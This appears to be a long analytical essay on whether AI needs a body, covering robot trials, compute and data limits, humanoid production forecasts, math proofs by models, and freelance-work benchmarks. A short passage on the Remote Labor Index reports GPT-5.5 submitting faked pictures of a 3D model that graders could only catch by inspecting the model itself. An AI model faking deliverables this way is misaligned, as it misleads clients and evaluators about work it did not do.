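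Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November after testing it on more than 200 tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that, compared with an earlier model, success rose from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% at taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table, and from 0% to 52% at brushing rubbish into a dustpan. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* advertises "human-level dexterity", which is hard to reconcile with the 52% success rate on the dustpan task.

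The same model controlled the arms and hands of a humanoid robot on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot took metal brackets from bulk bins and arranged them in the order the line needed, while a second model tracked the job's progress. The robot succeeded 96% of the time. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) adds that DeepMind didn't disclose how many trials there were or how long they lasted.

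A few percentage points make a large difference in a factory. Suppose a robot handles one item every 30 seconds for eight hours, which is 960 attempts:

| Success rate | Failures per shift |
|---|---|
| 96% (Mercedes-Benz pilot) | 38 |
| 99% (GEN-1 on its best tasks) | 10 |
| 99.9% (possible figure for warehouse picking) | 1 |

One person could probably look after dozens of robots that each fail once a shift. A robot that fails every 12 minutes saves much less labour.

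Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to other companies in October. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) shows a wheel loader filling a dump truck at a commercial site in Utah with no operator inside, and a two-armed robot smoothing parts for its own assembly after its makers spent four days adapting the model. Every customer adapted the model in much the same way, by recording demonstrations, training the model, testing it and using its failures to decide what to record next. This is a quick way to automate one job, but employers expect a new employee to learn without repeating such a process for every job.

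None of these trials asked a robot to assemble unfamiliar furniture, so that task probably still belongs at the bottom of the February table.

### Computing power

Robot models are small. Figure's *Helix* describes the company's first Helix model as a slow part that works out goals and a fast part that adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second. Curiosity's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)* reports that the slow part has about 7 billion parameters and runs 7 to 9 times a second, and that the fast part has about 80 million parameters.

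Processing each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so the total depends on the number of tokens in each update. For a robot, a token can be a patch of an image or a piece of a word. The table uses one token as a minimum and 500 as a guess for camera images and an instruction.

| Part of Helix | FLOP/s with 1 token per update | FLOP/s with 500 tokens per update |
|---|---|---|
| Slow part, 8 updates a second | 1.1e11 | 5.6e13 |
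| Fast part, 200 updates a second | 3.2e10 | 1.6e13 |
| Total | 1.4e11 | 7.2e13 |

The higher total is within Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain (1e13 to 1e17) but is only 7% of his central figure of 1e15. Newer robot models may be larger.

Robots could carry more computing power than this. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a computer made for robots, can do about 1e15 operations per second at four-bit precision, using up to 130 watts. Memory is a tighter limit, because the Thor has 128 gigabytes and storing the strengths of the brain's synapses would take roughly 100 terabytes.

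A robot can also use computing power in a data centre. Most of the applications that Physical Intelligence shows from its early customers did this, although some had trouble with their network connections. Distance is a problem for fast movements, because a controller that updates 200 times a second has only 5 milliseconds between updates, about the time a signal takes to travel through optical fibre to a data centre 500 kilometres away and back. Planning allows more time. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* gives "sub-second latency" as the requirement for a model that follows the progress of a task. So the fast part of a robot's controller has to stay on board or nearby, but the part that needs most of the computation can be farther away.

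Developers don't seem to be short of training compute either. According to 腾讯科技, Figure has committed $3.5 billion of computing to training Helix, though this is what it plans to spend, not what Helix has used so far. If a graphics processor rents for $2 an hour and sustains 4e14 FLOP/s, that would buy about 2.5e27 FLOP, 250 times the top of the lifetime estimate.

### Data and learning methods

Figure's *Introducing Index* argues that "Generalization is a Data Problem". Index is the company's collection of recordings of people going about everyday activities. As part of its test in the 30 homes, Figure compared two models that had the same design, settings and training data for the three chores, but it had pretrained only one of them on Index. That model succeeded in 56% of trials, and the other in 9%.

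The robot's body was the same in both cases, so better hands can't explain the difference. But the pretrained model used much more training compute, because it learned from more recordings. The experiment therefore shows the combined value of the data and the compute used to learn from it, not how much each contributed.

It also doesn't show that recordings of behaviour work better than text and pictures, because the weaker model had no pretraining. A comparison with Figure's previous model, Helix 02, comes closer to showing this. Helix 02 started from a vision-language model trained on images and text. Helix 2.5 started from random values and learned from Index before it learned the chores. It matched Helix 02's success rate with half as much data on the chores, even though Figure tested it in unfamiliar homes and tested Helix 02 in the place where it had trained.

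Pezzulo and colleagues think developers should start with action and add language later, so they would expect this result. But it supports their view only weakly, because Figure changed other things between the two models besides the order of learning, including the amount of behaviour data.

Generalist's results suggest that learning methods matter as well. Between GEN-0 and GEN-1, the average failure rate on the three tasks fell from 36% to 1%, while the training data roughly doubled. Generalist also used more computation, changed how it trained the model, and let robots improve by trial and error. These changes probably account for much of the gain, since doubling the data seems unlikely to reduce failures that much by itself.

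People still learn from far less experience than robots. A four-year-old can put toys in a basket in a stranger's house after about a thirtieth of the hours that GEN-1 trained on. The comparison is a little unfair, since GEN-1 can pack phones and few four-year-olds can. Even so, it suggests that children have better learning methods than robots, or that they inherit knowledge robots have to acquire.

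### Hands, touch and batteries

The best robot hands can now move in about as many independent ways as a human hand. The human fingers and thumb have about 21 independent movements, not counting the wrist. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a five-fingered robot hand with 22, which DeepMind's July model used to tie knots and seal a ziplock bag.

Counting joints leaves out strength, speed and touch. About 17,000 nerve fibres carry touch signals from the palm side of one human hand, and they help a person notice when a glass begins to slip. Many robots rely mostly on cameras, which can't see a surface once the fingers cover it.

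Better sensors seem to help. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* says touch sensors and cameras in the robot's palms made new tasks possible, such as picking out individual pills and pushing a precise volume from a syringe. But Figure introduced a new model at the same time, so the sensors may not explain all of the improvement. Among other changes, a neural network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code that kept the robot's movements stable.

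A better experiment would run the same model with two different hands, give it equal practice with each, and compare the results on the same tasks. DeepMind came close to this in July with Gemini Robotics 2, which can control both the 22-joint hand and a simple two-fingered gripper. However, Parada describes different tasks for each (knots and bags for the hand, tight packing for the gripper) and gives no success rates for either.

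Other results show how easily software adapts to a new body. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini Robotics 1.5 could transfer movements learned on one robot to another. By July 2026, a smaller model that runs on the robot itself could adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. This makes new bodies easier to try, but these results don't show how much a better body would improve performance.

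Having a person operate a robot remotely is a simple way to test whether its body is the problem. If the person can do a task that the robot's software can't, the body is good enough for that task. Loki Robotics ran cleaning robots in offices and on campuses for more than six months, and Rivière and Denain report that many unusual situations required a remote operator. When the operator succeeded, the robot's software was the limitation.

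The test can make a body look worse than it is. Generalist notes that remote operators are slow because they can't feel force, see the scene poorly and have to cope with delays. A program connected directly to the robot's sensors might do better with the same hands.

Batteries are a more definite limit. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours. Wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on slopes and rough ground. A factory can swap or recharge batteries, so short battery life mostly makes robots more expensive to use there. It would be a bigger problem on a farm or after an earthquake.

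For the household chores in these trials, the robot's body seems to be a smaller obstacle than its software. Pretraining raised Helix's success rate sixfold on unchanged hardware, and Physical Intelligence has achieved high precision with simple grippers. Nobody yet knows how much more software can improve performance before poor touch sensing becomes the limit.

### Is movement really harder than thought?

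Robots' slow progress seems to fit Moravec's paradox, the observation that movement is harder to automate than reasoning. If Erdil's evolutionary explanation is right, the skills that evolved earliest should be the hardest for engineers to match.

But the explanation seems to predict the wrong order among physical skills. Animals navigated long before any of them had hands, so navigation should be harder for robots than handling objects. In the Epoch AI survey it is easier. All three navigation tasks had reached at least the pilot stage, compared with only one of the other eleven tasks. Erdil could fairly reply that wheels and propellers let robots avoid the hardest parts of animal movement, and that handling objects relies on vision, which is also ancient. But that reply means a skill's age is a poor guide to when robots will acquire it.

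Critics of the paradox question whether there is a pattern to explain. People remember chess, which is hard for them but turned out to be easier for computers, and walking, which is easy for them but harder for machines. They seldom mention tasks that are easy for both, such as telling whether a light is on, or hard for both, such as predicting next year's share prices. If you leave out those two groups, whatever is easy for people will look hard for machines.

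To avoid this bias, researchers would have to choose tasks without knowing how machines perform on them. The Epoch AI survey can't settle the matter, because Rivière and Denain chose economically important tasks that robots had attempted often enough to judge.

Robots may also lag because they have less data to learn from. People have written down a great deal of their reasoning, but until recently hardly anyone recorded what their hands were doing. If this is the main reason robots lag, they should improve quickly as companies collect recordings, and Figure's rise from 9% to 56% fits that. Evolution might still explain why robots need so many more hours of experience than a child. The two explanations lead to different forecasts because companies can pay for more recordings, but matching hundreds of millions of years of evolution might take new ideas.

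### What each limit implies for dates

Computing power is not holding robots back, because a robot can already carry hardware that performs about 1e15 operations per second and send its slower work to a data centre. Progress in robotics therefore depends little on the price of chips, and raising the brain-based estimate by 10% for the body's contribution would barely change the forecast date. Raising it to 1e17 would matter more, because each robot would then need about a hundred Nvidia Thor computers.

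If data is the main limit, progress depends on how fast companies can collect it and how much each extra hour helps. In September, 腾讯科技 reported that Index was adding about 35 minutes of recordings every second, or 50,000 hours a day. At that rate, Figure could collect ten times as much data as GEN-1 trained on in about 100 days. 爱范儿 reports that the success rate rose predictably as Figure added pretraining data. But forecasters can't tell from a trend that has only reached 56% how long it will take to reach 99.9%. Even going from 96% to 99.9% would require eliminating 39 of every 40 failures.

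Better learning methods are the hardest to forecast, because nobody can say when someone will think of one. Generalist's progress is a reason for optimism, since GEN-1 came only five months after GEN-0. But that progress was on a few simple tasks, and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen may need something quite different.

Factories have to make robot hands in large numbers even if today's designs turn out to be good enough. If robots need better hands, engineers have to design them first.

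Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They don't expect this trend to be reliable, because it started from a tiny base and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

The scarcest parts are precision gearboxes, which let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world's current output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if nobody else bought any and the robots had fairly simple hands. More capable hands could lower that limit. Tesla's Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if most manufacturers chose similar designs, each robot could need three times as many gearboxes, which would reduce the limit to about 170,000 robots a year.

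Denain and Rivière also work through a scenario in which demand takes off at the end of 2027. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if money is no object, and usually more than two years in the West, so much of 2028 goes on building. They then judge how many humanoids the world could be making per year by the end of 2030:

| Humanoids per year | How likely |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million | Clearly achievable |
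| 5 to 10 million | Plausible if gearbox production expands aggressively and factories open on time |
| More than 15 million | Only if things go unusually well |

These forecasts cover only robot production. Denain and Rivière chose 2027 to make the timing concrete, and they don't predict when robots will be able to do most manual work. They also assume that people manage the expansion and that robots don't help build more robots. If either assumption is wrong, production could grow faster.

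Even 10 million humanoids would do less than 1% of the world's physical work if they took 3 to 10 times as long as a person on each task. Working 20 hours a day, they would replace 2.5 to 8 million people on eight-hour shifts, while billions of people do physical work. At human speed, the same robots would replace 25 million people.

Remote work needs a separate forecast because developers can copy software almost instantly. Once a model can do a desk job, the main physical limit on the number of copies is the supply of chips to run them. If AI became capable of every desk job and every manual job at the end of 2027, companies could start handing over desk jobs at once, using existing computers. On Denain and Rivière's figures, there would still be too few robots to do most manual jobs three years later.

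## What models without bodies can and cannot do

Companies can automate desk jobs before there are enough robots for manual jobs only if software can do desk jobs without a body. The strongest of the three embodiment claims, that a mind must have a body whenever it thinks, implies that software can't. By late 2026, models had done enough to test that claim and the two weaker ones, which are about how a mind acquires meaning and how the body shapes concepts.

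### Open problems in mathematics

Open problems are a good test of unfamiliar reasoning because a model can't have memorised answers that nobody had found. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of new results from one unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372. The model fully solved 63% of those 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

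One of them is a proof of computer scientist Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. It concerns puzzles in which a player gives every point in a network one of a fixed number of colours. Each link between two points has a rule that matches each colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, a computer can find it quickly, because choosing a colour for one point determines the colours of all the points connected to it. Khot conjectured that the puzzle becomes very hard when a few rules must be broken. If he is right, then with enough colours it is NP-hard to tell a puzzle where some colouring obeys 99% of the rules from one where no colouring obeys more than 1%. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of other problems that seem to have no fast method.

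The conjecture matters for many practical problems, such as dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A well-known fast method always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum number of links, and if the conjecture is true, guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard.

A computer has checked the proof in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics step by step. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. She found the paper almost unreadable without help from AI, and described its central construction as "some alien craziness" that resembled neither of the standard ones. The model had learned from published mathematics, but it doesn't seem to have found this idea there.

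In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends a statement about prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann made in 1859. The Lean version of the proof is 17.4 million lines long, according to Aaronson (2026), *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

The October results took surprisingly little computation. OpenAI puts the average at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, which Leech and colleagues convert very roughly to 1 to 20 million tokens. If the model uses 100 billion parameters per token, with two operations per parameter, that is 2e17 to 4e18 FLOP. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s would do that much computation in three minutes to just over an hour. Including the problems the model failed to solve, and assuming each took as much computation, raises the top figure to about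 12 hours per result. The number of parameters is a guess, but with ten times as many, the top figure would still be only about five days. Mathematicians had spent years on some of these problems, so a brain-only estimate of run-time compute is evidently not too low for this kind of work.

The model produced the proofs without limbs or senses of its own, which is close to decisive evidence against the claim that a mind needs a body whenever it thinks. An enactivist can still deny that the model was thinking, but that wouldn't change a forecast of what it can do.

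The proofs also count against a view in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025). Pothos and Widdows argue that achievements such as symphonies and scientific theories require invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness as well as language. They attribute the limits of chatbots to a lack of embodiment and an apparent lack of awareness. The Unique Games proof took invention and a great deal of complex inference, so those two don't depend on having a body. Pothos and Widdows could fairly reply that proposing a theory is harder than solving a problem somebody else has stated precisely, and people chose all 4,000 problems.

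Mathematics may also be the subject in which having a body matters least, because everything a proof depends on can be written down, which isn't true of carpentry.

### Paid projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers more ordinary work. It contains 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for paying clients. The projects include product design, architecture, video, audio, game development and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

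An AI agent gets the client's written brief and input files and must produce the finished work. Three people then compare the result with what the freelancer delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The score rose about sixteenfold in 13 months while the agents still had no bodies, so most of the improvement didn't require one.

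Better models explain only part of the rise. In the July tests, a second agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, took screenshots, checked them against the brief and sent the work back until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. Mazeika and colleagues had found that many early failures occurred because agents didn't check and fix their own work, especially visual or interactive work, so adding a critic was an obvious remedy. An agent that acts, observes the result and corrects it has the kind of contact with an environment that Ma and Narayanan call grounding without embodiment.

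A score of 100% on the index would not mean that AI could do every job, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve physical work, such as local photography, and those that require teamwork or conversations with the client. A score of 100% also isn't quite the human level, because the index compares each agent with the one freelancer who did the job, and a second freelancer might often fail to match the first.

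Models also fall short at desk work for reasons that have no obvious connection with bodies. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. New employees can have the same faults even though they have bodies, and they usually improve with feedback, which weakens the argument that a sense of what matters comes from having a living body with needs.

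### Houses that change shape

If lacking a body hurts models on the Remote Labor Index, it probably does so in projects about objects and spaces. People who have walked around houses know that doors and windows stay in place, but in 2025 agents produced pictures of a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. They also produced floor plans that didn't match the client's sketches.

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the agents' failures into four overlapping groups:

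| Problem | Share of AI deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Corrupt or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

The changing house belongs in the last and smallest group. An eight-second video in place of an eight-minute one, or a file that won't open, has nothing to do with spatial understanding. But poor quality could hide some spatial errors, so their true share could be higher than 14.8%.

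Spatial mistakes are also hard for AI to detect. In one 3D modelling project in the July round, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of its model, and a grader could discover this only by opening the model and inspecting its shape. AI graders overestimated GPT-5.5's automation rate nearly threefold. An AI that checks work can't help much if it has the same weakness as the AI that did the work, which may be one reason such projects remain difficult.

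In programming, tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI, but 新智元 reports that this pattern broke down across the index's wider range of work. The kind of work seems to matter more than how long it takes people. We would expect this if models lacked particular skills, such as keeping track of a three-dimensional object, but it doesn't show why they would lack them.

Newer models have made some progress on physical tasks. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 designed three working electronic devices from scratch and improved substantially on robotics evaluations. A working device is better evidence than a correct answer about circuits, because a design mistake would stop it from working. But engineers have written a great deal about circuits, and designing one doesn't require physical skills such as judging how hard to grip a screwdriver.

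### How people and models rate words

A more direct test of whether the body shapes concepts is to ask people and models the same questions about everyday words. Xu, Peng and colleagues did this for about 4,442 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), using human ratings from two existing collections, one from 829 people and the other from 3,500.

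Seven of the 18 scales covered qualities not directly about sensing or moving, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is. Six measured how much people experience it through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or feelings inside the body, and five measured how much they experience it through actions of the legs, arms, mouth, head or torso. Xu and colleagues gave four models the same instructions as the people and ran each model four times. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also trained on images.

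People don't agree perfectly about how much they experience a flower by smelling it. Xu and colleagues therefore checked whether a model agreed with individual people any less than those people agreed with one another. With four models, each scale gave four comparisons:

| Scales | Comparisons | Model not detectably worse than another person |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensing nor moving | 28 | 16 |
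| Sensing | 24 | 4 |
| Moving | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 accounts for all six successes in the last two rows.

A second analysis looked at how words relate to each other. Pasta and roses both smell strongly, but pasta is more like noodles once taste and appearance count too. For every pair of words x and y, Xu and colleagues calculated the distance between their ratings,

d(x, y) = √ Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

where i runs over the scales in one group, such as the six senses. They then measured how well a model's distances correlated with each person's. For OpenAI's two models, the correlation was only about 0.02 lower for sensing than for the scales that involve neither sensing nor moving, but 0.21 lower for moving. For Google's two models, it was 0.22 to 0.24 lower for both. So the common summary, that models match people worst on movement, describes OpenAI's models better than Google's.

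To estimate the effect of training on images, Xu and colleagues compared OpenAI's and Google's image-trained models with each company's text-only model. The improvement tended to be larger on scales that correlate with sight in human ratings, such as how easy something is to imagine, than on unrelated scales, such as taste. A scale's correlation with sight explained 70% of the variation in improvement between scales for OpenAI's models and 26% for Google's.

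This suggests that images help with visual knowledge, but the models also differed in other ways, so Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the effect of images. Their results for individual scales show that much besides images affected the scores. The table shows how much better people agree with one another than a model agrees with them, in standard deviations. Zero means the model agrees with a person as well as another person does, and a negative number means it agrees better.

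| Scale | GPT-3.5 (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | Gemini (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 1.44 | −0.47 | 1.79 |
| Touch | 1.25 | −0.43 | 3.84 |
| Taste | 2.79 | 0.05 | 5.03 |
| Smell | 2.26 | 0.30 | 4.22 |
| Hearing | 1.49 | 1.11 | 4.16 |
| Arm and hand | 1.16 | −0.40 | 1.85 |
| Torso | 1.03 | 0.36 | 1.88 |

GPT-4 nearly closed the gap with people on taste, although it cannot taste and images have no flavour. Gemini was also trained on images but did far worse, so something other than images must explain much of GPT-4's lead, perhaps its size, its training text or more consistent answers. GPT-4 also agreed with people slightly more than they agreed with each other about which things people experience with their hands.

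These models are several generations old, so the gaps in the table don't indicate what a late-2026 model would score. But the results show that a model can close most of such a gap without acquiring the missing sense. They don't show that it could use a hand, because a model can know that people experience cups with their hands without knowing how to pick one up, which a robot needs to know.

### Why the gaps exist

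Models' apparent errors about the physical world have three plausible explanations. The models may need a body, they may have had too little of the right data, or the tests may be misleading.

A lack of data could explain most of this evidence. Xu and colleagues suggest it as one possible reason for the weak results on movement, since people seldom describe their movements in words. They also suggest that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. GPT-4's results for arms and hands make the second explanation less likely, at least for the kind of knowledge a rating can measure. Figure's robot also improved greatly after pretraining on recordings of people, with no change to its body.

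Tests can underestimate a model. It may know that a flower smells and still give an odd number when someone asks for a rating from zero to five. Tests can also overestimate a model. Pothos and Widdows describe how schools and civil services came to identify intelligence with written answers, so that the person who could write down what was wrong with a boiler seemed cleverer than the one who mended it. Many AI benchmarks inherit this bias. A model could pass a written exam on boilers and be unable to fix one, so high scores on such exams are weak evidence that it doesn't need a body.

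To separate the explanations, researchers could train several models of the same size with the same amount of compute, changing only part of the data. Suppose the task is to predict what will happen in a kitchen when someone tips, drops or stacks things:

| Model | Extra training |
|---|---|
| Reader | More text |
| Viewer | Video from a simulated kitchen |
| Passenger | The same video, with a record of the actions that produced it |
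| Actor | The same amount of time in the kitchen, choosing its own actions |

If models lack only data, the viewer and passenger should beat the reader, and the actor should do no better than the passenger. If models need to act for themselves, the actor should clearly beat the passenger, as the walking kittens beat the ones in baskets. If the test is the problem, all four might do badly on written questions and much better when they can answer by pointing to a picture.

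The actor should choose its actions in one run, and the passenger should train on the recording of that run, so that both receive identical data. Otherwise the actor might do better because it happened to see more interesting events. Even if the actor clearly did better, this would show that a model needs to act in a simulation, which takes some computation, not that it needs a physical body.

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, propose comparing networks that learn from language with networks that learn only from other data. They expect the networks without language to achieve the kinds of intelligence animals have, but to struggle with analogies and working out what others believe. If they are right, language contributes something that more video and more practice can't easily replace. A developer who started with action alone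 might still need language to reach human level.

### Borrowed bodies

Harnad points out that any grounding language models have comes from people. One could therefore object that none of these models really lacks a body, because they rely on the results of human sensing and acting.

Lupyan and colleagues explain how this could work, though they aren't defending embodiment. People invent words for distinctions that are useful to creatures like them. Few people could invent numbers by themselves, for example, but almost anyone can learn number words, and those who never learn them have trouble keeping track of exact quantities. A vocabulary is a compressed record of what many people have found worth noticing. To predict the next word well, a large enough network has to learn something about the world that led people to write as they did. Lupyan and colleagues argue that this includes how colours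 and sounds relate to each other and what causes what, which many researchers thought nobody could learn by passive observation.

Much of the models' knowledge did come from people with bodies, as the objection says. But the objection also makes it very hard to test the claim that a mind must have had a body, because almost any success can be credited to what the model learned from those people. The clearest exceptions are programs that don't learn from people. AlphaGo Zero, for example, started with only the rules of Go and learned by playing against itself. But Go is a small, artificial world whose pieces don't stand for anything.

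Even if the objection is right, it does little to raise compute estimates. If a model can learn from text what people learned by having bodies, its developers don't have to give it a body or simulate one. Suppose 100 million people wrote the training text, and each had a brain that performed 1e24 FLOP by the age of 30. Together, their brains would have performed 1e32 FLOP, about five million times the 2e25 FLOP in the earlier estimate for a leading model's training run. None of this computation belongs in an estimate of what developers need, because the text already exists. It would matter only to someone who wanted to produce human-level AI without using anything people had written.

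Models without bodies learn physical skills less well, because they can learn only from what people have recorded. Cookbook instructions to knead dough until it feels elastic are useful to readers who can feel the dough and have felt something elastic before. A model can learn from the same books that kneading takes about ten minutes and that wet dough sticks, but it won't learn how much force to use at each moment, since hardly any cook could write that down.

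Companies can give models more of what people have learned through their bodies by recording people's hands, as Generalist does with its wearable devices. But a new skill has no recordings yet. The first surgeon to use a new kind of instrument has no description of how it feels when it slips, and has to find out by using it carefully. A robot would have to do the same, or wait until enough surgeons had used the instrument while wearing sensors. How much practice the robot would need depends on how much of what it already knows carries over, and tests based on proofs or freelance projects don't measure that.
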